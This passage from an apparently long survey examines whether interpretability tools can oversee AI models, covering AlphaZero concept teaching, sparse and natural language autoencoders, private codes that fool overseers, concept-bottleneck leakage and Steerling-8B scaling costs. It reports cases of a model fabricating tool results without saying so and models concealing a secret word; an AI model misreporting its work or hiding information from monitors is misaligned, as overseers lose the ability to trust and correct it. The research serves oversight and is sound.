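The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
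|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, unless the true error is well above this minimum.

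It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and admit that the lessons may only have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves. They controlled for this kind of effect in the AI students by training some of them on random positions, but they had no comparison group for the grandmasters.

In one puzzle from the lessons, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later, so the extra bishop move is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Without the advance, the sacrifice loses. One player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the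 lesson and two of four afterwards.

The researchers concede that it isn't obvious exactly what the example positions for this concept have in common. They gave the players only positions and moves, with no written description or label for the concept. So the players learned from AlphaZero's output, although the network's internals determined which puzzles they saw. The study therefore falls between inspecting a model to extract its knowledge and using a chess program in the ordinary way.

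AlphaZero is also not the kind of model the proposal calls for. It learned by trying to win and it searches for good moves, so it is an agent, though only within chess. The study is decent evidence that experts can learn something from a network that plays better than they do, but it provides little evidence about whether a model trained only to predict would contain equally useful knowledge.

### Looking for knowledge in biology models

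Extraction would matter more in science than in chess, and researchers have begun to try it on models of DNA, proteins and cells. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, it describes an activation h with a long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any one input:

f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e), ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that ĥ comes close to h while few features are active. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept.

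*Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for models of DNA, makes this a routine procedure. The software runs DNA sequences through a model, fits a sparse autoencoder to the activations, and then checks which features predict known properties, such as whether a sequence contains a certain pattern. The paper describes this as an initial step, not a fully validated tool for discovery. That caution is warranted because the software can name a feature only by matching it to something biologists already measure, so a feature that matches nothing might be a discovery or noise.

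The most informative recent case is discouraging. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, catalogued over 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. The models had learned a lot of biology, including which genes belong to the same pathway and which proteins interact, but very little about which genes control which others. Even in a control analysis that drew on several tissues, only 5 of 48 transcription factors (the proteins that switch genes on and off) gave a positive result.

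Kendiukhov attributes this to the models, not to the method of reading them. If the activity of two genes rises and falls together, a model can use one to predict the other, whether or not either controls the other. But someone designing a drug needs to know what will happen if they block one of them. Microscope AI relies on people acting on what they learn from a model, and these models predicted well without capturing the causal information people would need.

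Interpreting a model's features also takes a lot of work. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses language models to label the features of a model that predicts protein structure, and saves effort by checking only features that recur in independently trained autoencoders. This cut the number of evaluations per interpretable feature by a factor of about 4.4, but it found only a little over half of the interpretable features. If one feature in ten were interpretable, finding one would take about 2.3 evaluations instead of ten. The paper also turns each label into a prediction that could prove false, which seems like the right standard for anything extracted from a model.

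It isn't clear in theory what a feature should correspond to. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a language model's activation is approximately a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of each possible value of each concept, given the text. They use this result to design a method for recovering those log-probabilities. The proof assumes that human-interpretable concepts, such as tense or topic, generated the text. That is reasonable for text like cover letters, but when a model knows things people don't, the main question is whether human-interpretable concepts can describe what it knows.

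### How extraction differs from oversight in use

Bricman accepts that Microscope AI and his tethers would both make a model's internal concepts readable. But he says Microscope AI extracts knowledge once, from a system that may never be deployed, whereas a tether is for overseeing and directing a system while it is in use.

| | Extraction once | Oversight in use |
|---|---|---|
| What people read | General knowledge that the model acquired in training | The model's activations on a particular input |
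| When they read it | After training, at their own pace | Each time the model runs |
| Who acts | People | The model |
| What a misreading costs | A false belief, which people can test before they rely on it | Possibly a harmful action that nobody stops |
| Whether reading must keep pace with the model | No | Yes, if it is to prevent an action |
| Whether the model can change afterwards | The copy under study stays fixed, though its knowledge may go out of date | Yes, and after further training the old reading may no longer apply |

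The biggest advantage of extraction is that people have time to check what was extracted. A biologist who doubts a feature's label can run an experiment, and a chess player who doubts a plan can analyse it for a week. An overseer watching an agent that is about to delete a company's files doesn't have time for checks like these.

Oversight in use also has to work repeatedly. Suppose a monitor catches 99.9% of harmful plans, and a widely used agent forms 1,000 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that the monitor catches all 1,000 is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Extraction errors don't accumulate this way, although a single false belief can mislead many people before anyone corrects it.

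But extraction gives up the model's labour, which is what most users want. The chatbot can correct a million cover letters, whereas someone would have to read a book about German speakers' mistakes, drawn from the same network, and then correct the letters themselves. Olah doubts that microscopes can compete, so he puts more hope in other uses of interpretability. Hubinger adds that a group of developers with a strong lead might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time.

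The proposal looks most practical for a small number of important decisions that people would want to be involved in anyway, such as choosing a research direction. It can't control a robot's hand, and it makes no sense for decisions too minor to justify paying a person to take part.

Extraction also depends on people being able to learn the extracted concepts. After their lessons, some of the best chess players in the world still missed more than half of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues chose players of that level because they thought the concepts might be just within their reach, and they suspect that other people would need to be taught differently. A tether also requires an overseer to understand the translation, but the overseer only has to judge a plan, not learn to carry it out.

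Extraction seems clearly safer for the questions it can answer, but those are a small part of what people use models for. Other uses will need some form of oversight while the model is in use.

### Where the two approaches overlap

Suppose researchers study a frozen language model and find the direction for "German speaker". Publishing it as a finding about language is extraction, while installing it as a probe that checks every incoming letter is oversight in use. As a probe, the direction must also work on unusual letters and after every later round of training. Researchers can also use a direction to control a model as well as monitor it. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues changed how AlphaZero played by amplifying a concept's direction inside it.

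An audit before release is another borderline case. Researchers examine the model once, as they would with microscope AI, but they do so because the model is going to act. Anthropic's audits of Claude with natural language autoencoders are an example. Olah ranks auditing first among the benefits of interpretability, ahead of microscope AI, because developers who find a dangerous flaw can discard the model and train another. He adds that this requires a model that isn't actively deceiving the tools.

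Better teaching would make it even harder to separate extracting a model's knowledge from using the model. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see from its responses why their plans fail. This would probably help people learn, but the program would then be in regular use as a tutor. That is harmless with a chess program, but if the tutor were a language model that could mislead its pupils, someone would have to oversee the lessons.

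Hubinger's description of microscope AI also allows the extracted insights to guide actions "in some automated way". That would recover some of the lost labour, and people would not have to absorb everything. But it would also reintroduce a system that acts in the world, and its safety would depend on whether people could understand it better than the model that the knowledge came from.

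## Does the readable layer say what the model is computing?

An overseer who reads a model's concepts while it runs has little time to check them, so it is very important that they accurately reflect what the model is computing.

Suppose the overseer reads "German speaker" beside the cover letter. The phrase could encode something else, such as the length of the letter. It could have its ordinary meaning but be false, because the applicant is Polish. It could be true but incomplete, if the applicant's age also affects the reply and no readable concept mentions it. Or the model could have recorded the applicant's first language without using it, and would have corrected "since six years" the same way for anyone. These failures need different tests, and a method can pass one test and fail the rest.

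### Swapping "red" and "blue"

Bricman raised the problem of codes as an objection to his own proposal. Suppose the translator T writes "blue" whenever the model represents red, and "red" whenever it represents blue. The second translator, B, reverses the swap and recovers the original activation perfectly, but a human reader mistakes red for blue and blue for red.

As an invented example, let the activation be (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue. The adequacy error is zero for both the plain translation and the swapped one, and the fluency penalty is only slightly higher for the swap. People write about red roses and blue skies more often than blue roses and red skies, but most sentences about cars or coats work equally well with either colour. If the plain translation has a penalty of 3 nats per colour word, and the swap adds 3 nats in one sentence out of twenty, the average penalty rises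 only from 3 to 3.15 nats.

Training might not undo the swap, even though the plain translation scores slightly better. If only T switched to the right words, B would rebuild (0, 1) where the model had (1, 0), a squared error of 2. This far exceeds the 0.15-nat gain, so both translators would have to change together.

Bricman wasn't sure how serious the problem is. He suspected that a code that stays fluent in every context would have to match the model's concepts to human ones almost completely, and he asked for counterexamples. He also pointed out that machine translation uses a limited set of human-matched sentence pairs to fix meanings. A tether could likewise use situations for which both the model's activation and a human description exist. For example, if the model sees a red flower that a person has captioned "a red flower", and T gives "red" a probability of 1%, the loss on that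 word is 4.6 nats.

Matched examples work for flowers because people can see the flowers. Nobody can write the correct caption for a plan to deceive, because nobody knows for certain which activations contain one. This is close to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï notes that anyone who runs an experiment that labels descriptions of an activation as true or false has either solved this problem or assumed that it doesn't arise. Most tests avoid it by using claims about the input text, which people can check, so they test only the easy case.

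### Private codes in artificial stories

Dingeto's template stories allow an unusually clean test, because the correct content is known exactly. The test changes one claim in a description and measures how much worse the rebuilt activation becomes. The score for a reconstruction is

s = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f)

where cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine of the angle between the rebuilt and the original activation, and f is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers s by more than a threshold, for instance 0.05. A grounded claim can still be false.

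In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. An autoencoder trained on an ordinary model described the activation as a story about Mia at the market with a mirror, who later paints and finds a shell. The description scored 0.94 even though it got the place, the activity and both objects wrong.

| Word in the description | Correct word | Drop in score when the word changes |
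|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. "Paint" is the most revealing. The software saved the activation before the story reached the activity, so the activation couldn't contain the activity and the word must have carried other information.

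Such private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, although nothing in the training rewarded secrecy. Dingeto then had a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions. The grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the parts of the story that carried codes, while true claims stayed grounded. If the second reconstructor were simply worse, the true claims would have lost their grounding too.

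No codes appeared in the five runs on models trained with RECAP, which keeps chosen content easy to decode. For the same story, the new description correctly named the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by about a third. In a smaller test, supervising just one part of the story was enough to prevent codes. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the unsupervised parts and cannot explain why they didn't.

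### Auditing a released autoencoder

The same test gave a different result for an autoencoder that researchers had already released for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. Its descriptions scored an average of 0.84 on ordinary web text. Yet when Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, only about 2% were grounded (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold).

This is a lower bound, because the test misses a lot. In a related check, the reconstructor picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. As a rough correction, if the main test misses as much, the true share would be around 7% or 8%, which is still small.

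The score depended on the description's gist, since paraphrasing the description lowered the score only to 0.75, but masking its content words lowered it to 0.04. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general topic. So most of the missing details were probably not in the activation in any easily readable form, and the verbalizer supplied plausible ones. An overseer who reads these descriptions for their themes, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise, will be misled much less often than one who relies on names and numbers.

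Audits of this kind can easily go wrong. Only 68% of the edits were valid from one language model that Dingeto used to edit the claims, mostly because it also rewrote neighbouring text. This inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The published figures use another model, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

Training the verbalizer with a reward for grounded text raised the reward but did not improve its results in the claim-by-claim audit, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

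Checking the text against probes works better, as long as the activation holds the content in readable form. In the story experiments, Dingeto flagged a claim whenever a probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. On an ordinary model, this caught only 27 of 733 false claims about content the activation could have held, because the probes were rarely confident enough. On a RECAP model, there were no false claims of this kind, and the probes could confirm every true one.

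A harder test on Pythia-160M replaced true words in its descriptions with the false words that lowered the reconstruction score least. The score fell only about an eighth as much as it did with random false words. With RECAP, the probes still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51, or chance, without it. The reconstruction score is therefore a poor way to detect false words, and a probe is a good way only for content that developers chose to keep decodable.

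### Telling a true description from a nearly true one

Denamganaï tested a released autoencoder for the same family of models on a task like an overseer's, which is to pick the true description of an activation from several. The autoencoder's own reconstructor took the overseer's place. It rebuilt an activation from each description, and the test selected the description whose rebuilt activation was closest to the original. This favours the autoencoder, because a human overseer can't compare anything with the original activation.

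When the rival descriptions came from other conversations, the correct description won all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against copies of itself in which another language model had changed a single claim, for instance from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. This second figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with guessing.

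The problem was that harmless rewording increased the reconstruction error much more than a false claim did. A false claim in otherwise unchanged wording increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A description of a different conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

Denamganaï attributes this to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never requires a description to rule out a false alternative. The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment covers one autoencoder and doesn't prove it.

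The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. If the original was wrong about the trademark, the edit replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect the original to do better. Since these descriptions contain many invented details, some of the poor result may come from bad descriptions rather than the reconstructor's failure to recognise good ones. Either problem would be bad for an overseer, but better training of the verbalizer would help only with bad descriptions.

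### Do released autoencoders use private codes?

Denamganaï expected to find private codes but found little sign of them. A language model that had not trained with the pair reworded the descriptions while keeping their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Still, the outside model's wording did slightly more damage than the verbalizer's own alternatives. About one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, and a reader could not identify these cases from the text.

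The contrast with Dingeto's stories is smaller than it looks. In the stories, each part of the template had between 8 and 20 possible words, and "market" fits the sentence as well as "forest" does. A pair can use such interchangeable words for any purpose without making the text less fluent. The released pair describes varied text in open-ended English and starts from a much larger language model, in which words already have firm meanings. In Dingeto's own audit of a released pair, the score also held up after paraphrasing, which agrees with Denamganaï's result.

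The two tests would also catch different codes. Rewording breaks a code that depends on the exact choice of words. But it might only turn "a blue flower" into "a flower that is blue", so a pair that had swapped the meanings of "red" and "blue" would still pass. Comparing grounded claims with known facts would expose the swap. Denamganaï's result therefore makes one kind of code unlikely but does not rule out the other.

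Two results give some reason to keep this question open. On Pythia-160M without RECAP, Dingeto found that up to 48% of the words in the descriptions were grounded but only 6% were true. Denamganaï also reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who first trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately implausible summaries. After full training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal autoencoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations almost as well from text that is nearly all wrong.

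The same survey of earlier work reports Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, which suggests the descriptions rely on ordinary English. The loss from switching was equal to roughly 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had added. On balance, released autoencoders seem to communicate mostly in normal language, with some conventions of their own. For now, invented details look like a bigger problem than these conventions.

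### What reconstruction cannot test

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that more training on the same objective won't fix this. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, the part about softening bad news could be missing or false, and the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

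When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin", and an analysis of the network suggested that it had first represented Texas. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". If the analysis had been wrong about the feature's role, the replacement should not have had this effect.

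Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by removing them. According to Šekrst and Geld, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld read this as evidence that the score rises with closeness to the right topic, and that true claims help only because they tend to be closest to it. All the claims were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for claims about the model's reasoning.

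Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, but it fits the measurements by Dingeto and Denamganaï. It is weaker against editing a description and steering the model with the difference, because that tests what the model does. Šekrst and Geld answer that steering shows that an activation affects behaviour, but not that the activation is, say, a belief about rewards. They also object that the usual advice to confirm every finding by another method is hardest to follow where it matters most, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden aims.

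Researchers can partly get around this by testing the autoencoder on models that hide something the researchers already know. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, and training the autoencoder on such differences improved the results on models it had not seen. These descriptions must have drawn on the activations, though a single word is much easier to recognise than a motive.

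In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some of the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests the model represented the result as fake. Results on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare autoencoders. Their reward for factual claims reduced false statements, but it covers only claims that a judge can check against the text. An autoencoder trained this way could describe the text accurately and still be wrong about why the model answered as it did.

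### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck has no free text in which to invent details, but its scores can carry more than their names suggest. Take the earlier model that screens cover letters by relevant experience (weight 2) and written English (weight 3), with a pass mark of 3. Suppose the company's past decisions favoured younger applicants. A model trained to reproduce those decisions has no concept for age, but it can adjust the score for written English:

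| Applicant | Relevant experience | Written English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.7 | 0.60 | 3.20, pass |
| Older | 0.7 | 0.52 | 2.96, fail |

If human labellers rated both letters as well written, both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the 0.08 difference between the scores encodes the applicants' ages. An overseer would wrongly conclude that the older applicant failed because of slightly weaker English.

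*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the discovery of leakage to two 2021 papers, one by Mahinpei and colleagues and one by Margeloiu and colleagues. It adds that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and interventions less reliable. For example, if the recruiter raises the English score to correct a mistake, the model may respond as if the applicant were younger.

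*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helped it predict that a person was male. Such leakage doesn't make the answers worse, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it.

The same paper therefore measures leakage using the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the answer. It trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from those true values and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the true values give an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.50 and the model's scores give 0.75, the gap of 0.25 comes from information that the concepts shouldn't contain.

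Other measures use mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), there is task leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted concept, C its true value and Y the answer. For example, if half of all applicants pass and writing quality has nothing to do with it, the true concept carries no information about the result. If the decimals of the predicted score reveal every decision, the prediction carries 0.69 nats, all of it leakage. Predicted concepts can also carry more information about each other than their true values do.

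*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds for four designs, with one training run each:

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

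The concept embedding model leaks almost twice as much as the standard design, which makes sense because a vector can hold more extra information than a single number. The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage therefore doesn't mean that the concepts explain the answer.

These measurements are also still unsettled. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data, where they controlled the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information.

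### Removing the extra information

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final layer. In the hiring example, 0.60 and 0.52 both become 1, and the two applicants get the same result. A model could still encode age by predicting some concepts incorrectly, but those errors would lower its measured concept accuracy. Rounding also discards legitimate differences between good and excellent English.

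Leakage is harder to detect when it is already in the labels. In Sun and colleagues' text classifier, for example, the corrected labels for concepts such as "overpriced" contain some of the review's overall sentiment. Comparing predicted concepts with these labels would show no leakage, because the sentiment would count as part of the concept. Only new labels from people who judge the price complaint by itself would reveal it.

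### The unnamed channels of Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B has two explicit channels for unnamed information, its unknown part and its residual. This probably reduces leakage into the named scores, because the unknown part can carry extra information that might otherwise be encoded under the wrong name. But the overseer then has to know how much of each answer comes from the unnamed channels.

Madsen and colleagues report that models trained with more computing power predicted the named concepts more accurately, separated the known and unknown parts more cleanly, relied more on concepts and less on the residual, and had concept vectors that matched their labels better. This is encouraging evidence that larger models need not drift away from their labels.

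It doesn't show how much an overseer can read, because the measure of reliance on concepts doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones. An overseer would want the contribution of named concepts reported separately, ideally for individual answers as well as on average, because the unusual answers matter most.

The independence loss can also fail to separate the parts, because it penalises correlation, and two quantities can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other. Suppose a named concept has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and an unnamed one has scores of 1, 0 and 1 in the same cases. Their correlation is zero, yet the named score determines the unnamed one. A stronger check would be to train new probes on the unknown part and the residual, and test whether they can still decode "German language".

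The model can also use a label to represent something other than what the label names. If it needs to represent the writer's first language for the cover letter and the library has no label for that, it might use an unknown concept, or it might raise the score for "German language" on a letter that never mentions German. The overseer would take the raised score to mean that the letter is about German.

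### Information that a model stores but does not use

These tests all check whether the readable text or score matches what is in the model. A description can pass them and still be a bad explanation of the model's output, because a model can hold information that doesn't affect its output. The standard way to test for an effect is patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from a different input and see whether the output changes.

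Dingeto reports that patching the activation that RECAP had made readable barely affected the model's behaviour, with an effect of about 0.003. Probes could verify that the chosen content was there, but the model hardly used it at that point. RECAP can therefore help an overseer confirm that a chatbot has registered the applicant's first language, but not that the chatbot's reply depended on it. Dingeto presents this as a limit of the method. Optimising a model against any reader, including a probe, can also make that reader unreliable.

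The designs differ most on this point. In a strict bottleneck, the output can depend only on the concept scores, and with a linear final layer the weights show how much each score matters. A tether would have a similar property if it overwrote activations with their translations. RECAP, natural language autoencoders and tethers that rely only on loss terms all leave the original activation in place, so for each finding researchers have to show separately that the model uses what the readable layer describes. They did this in the rhyme experiment with Claude by editing "rabbit" to "mouse", which changed the next line about half the time.

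Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal what information the model uses, without an intervention. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and ran the model again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A judge then had to determine from a description of the model's activation whether the square had influenced the answer.

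Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the autoencoder helped, possibly because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading activations, including autoencoders, predicted the effect of prompt edits no better than the transcript alone did. If that holds generally, an overseer who wants to know whether the applicant's first language influenced the reply should remove the clues to that language from the letter and run the chatbot again.

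## What the constraint costs, and whether a fixed human vocabulary is enough

Suppose a strict bottleneck lets a chatbot use only named concepts, and the list includes "non-native writer" but no specific first languages. In its reply to the cover letter, the next word is either "German" or "French". It is clear from the letter that the word should be "German", but the listed concept fits both words equally well. The chatbot therefore gives "German" a probability of one half and incurs a loss of 0.69 nats on a word it could have predicted perfectly without the bottleneck.

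For the best possible predictor, the extra loss from a strict bottleneck is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | X) = I(X; Y | C)

where X is the input, C the named concepts computed from it, Y the next word, and H the uncertainty that remains. The right-hand side is the information about the next word that the input contains and the concepts leave out.

Developers can reduce this loss by adding the missing concept to the list. They can also let the model use information outside the named concepts, which restores performance but doesn't show the overseer what that information is. A small loss in performance could therefore mean that the vocabulary is nearly complete, or that the model is getting the missing information some other way.

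### Strict lists in image recognition

The cost of a strict list is easiest to see in image classifiers. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-CBM*, compared several kinds of concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Images | No bottleneck | Concept bottleneck | Concept scores rounded to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 82.5% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
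| Animals | 95.3% | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| Blood cells | 99.7% | 98.8% | 95.9% |

On the bird task, using a list of 112 concepts such as bill colour lowers accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and rounding the concept scores lowers it by another 4.4. The decimals evidently contain useful information, either real uncertainty about a concept or leakage. On the blood cell task, the unrounded bottleneck lowers accuracy by less than a point. The loss seems to depend on how well the list suits the task, which may be why Sun and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they classified reviews and other short texts.

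A concept can also be on the list but slightly misplaced. For example, a developer might take the direction for "striped" from a text model, and it might not quite match the way stripes look in photographs. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, let training adjust the concepts' representations within limits meant to keep them interpretable. A simple limit of this kind would be

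minimise L(v) subject to ‖v − v₀‖ ≤ r

where v₀ is the original direction, v the adjusted one and r the distance it may move. If v₀ is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the data favour (0.8, 0, 0.6), a limit of r = 0.1 lets the direction move to about (0.67, 0, 0.73).

Liang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical model of the data, their algorithm reaches zero loss while the result becomes more interpretable. On large image benchmarks, they report better accuracy than existing explainable methods with much less computation. Badly fitted concepts may therefore cause part of the performance loss that seems to come from interpretability. But a loose limit on adjustment would let a concept's direction drift until its name no longer fits, and adjustment cannot add a concept that is missing from the list.

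### The price of RECAP's word lists

For language models, RECAP gives some idea of how the constraint's effect on prediction changes with the length of the list of chosen words. Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M with and without the heads that keep those words decodable, and compared the prediction losses. "Balanced" means the head loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which a word was present.

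| Chosen words | Type of head loss | Weight of head loss | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 nats |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 nats |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 nats |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14 to 0.20 nats |

The 0.010-nat increase comes from three pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true increase could be zero. An increase of 0.14 to 0.20 nats is more serious because it raises perplexity by 15% to 22%.

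Performance dropped at least fourteen times as much with 512 words as with 64, but the 512-word runs also gave the head loss ten times the weight, so the difference can't be attributed to vocabulary size alone. With the weight held at 1.0, going from 64 words to 512 roughly doubles or triples the drop, though the type of head loss changes too. Pythia-160M is tiny, and a larger model may have more room to keep extra content readable.

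RECAP requires certain information to be readable but doesn't restrict what else the model uses. These figures therefore measure the penalty for adding readable content, which could be much smaller than the penalty for restricting a model to it.

### Steerling-8B's scaling study

Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling-8B, made the most ambitious measurements. They trained four families of models: a standard language model, a diffusion model that fills in hidden tokens, and a version of each with the concept module.

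For a given amount of computing, they trained four to six sizes of model and gave the smaller ones more text, so that the total stayed about the same. A curve through the results shows which size reaches the lowest loss. They repeated this at four compute budgets per family, covering three orders of magnitude across the study, and fitted

L* = a·C^α

where L* is the lowest loss for compute C. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

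| Family | α | Loss after ten times the compute, as a share of the earlier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.060 | 87% |
| Standard with concepts | −0.070 | 85% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 89% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 85% |

Model families with concepts improved slightly faster with scale than those without. They would have improved more slowly if the constraint's penalty had grown with scale. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset for each type of model.

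The offset is in the exponents, so the gap in loss isn't constant. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with concepts would gain about 7% on their standard counterparts, and 12% on their diffusion counterparts, with every thousandfold increase in compute, and would eventually predict better than both.

The researchers give a more mundane explanation. The concept library has the same size in every model, so the concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which wastes their capacity, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The curve gets steeper as this handicap fades with scale, so the researchers expect the true long-run rate to be lower than the fitted one. A large penalty that grows with scale looks unlikely in the range they tested, but the fading handicap could hide a small one.

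They also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss, with a formula that treats model size P and the amount of text D separately:

L(P, D) = L∞ + A_P/P^α + A_D/D^β

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, and α and β are new exponents. The formula predicted 2.61 nats and the real model reached 2.72. This forecast was fairly close, and much better than the 2.25 nats from extending the simpler fit. But its error of 0.11 nats is larger than RECAP's loss penalty for 64 words, so a forecast this accurate can't rule out penalties of that size.

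Madsen and colleagues briefly report that, in trials with models of about 1 billion parameters, they tried removing the residual channel so that all information had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. The models lost so much capability that the researchers kept the channel. A bottleneck made only of named concepts would presumably reduce capability even more.

The small offset thus comes from adding a named channel to a model that can still use unnamed ones. It doesn't show how much worse a language model would perform with a strict bottleneck, or with a tether that overwrites activations with their translations.

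### Steerling-8B against other models

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The averages in percent are:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
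| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

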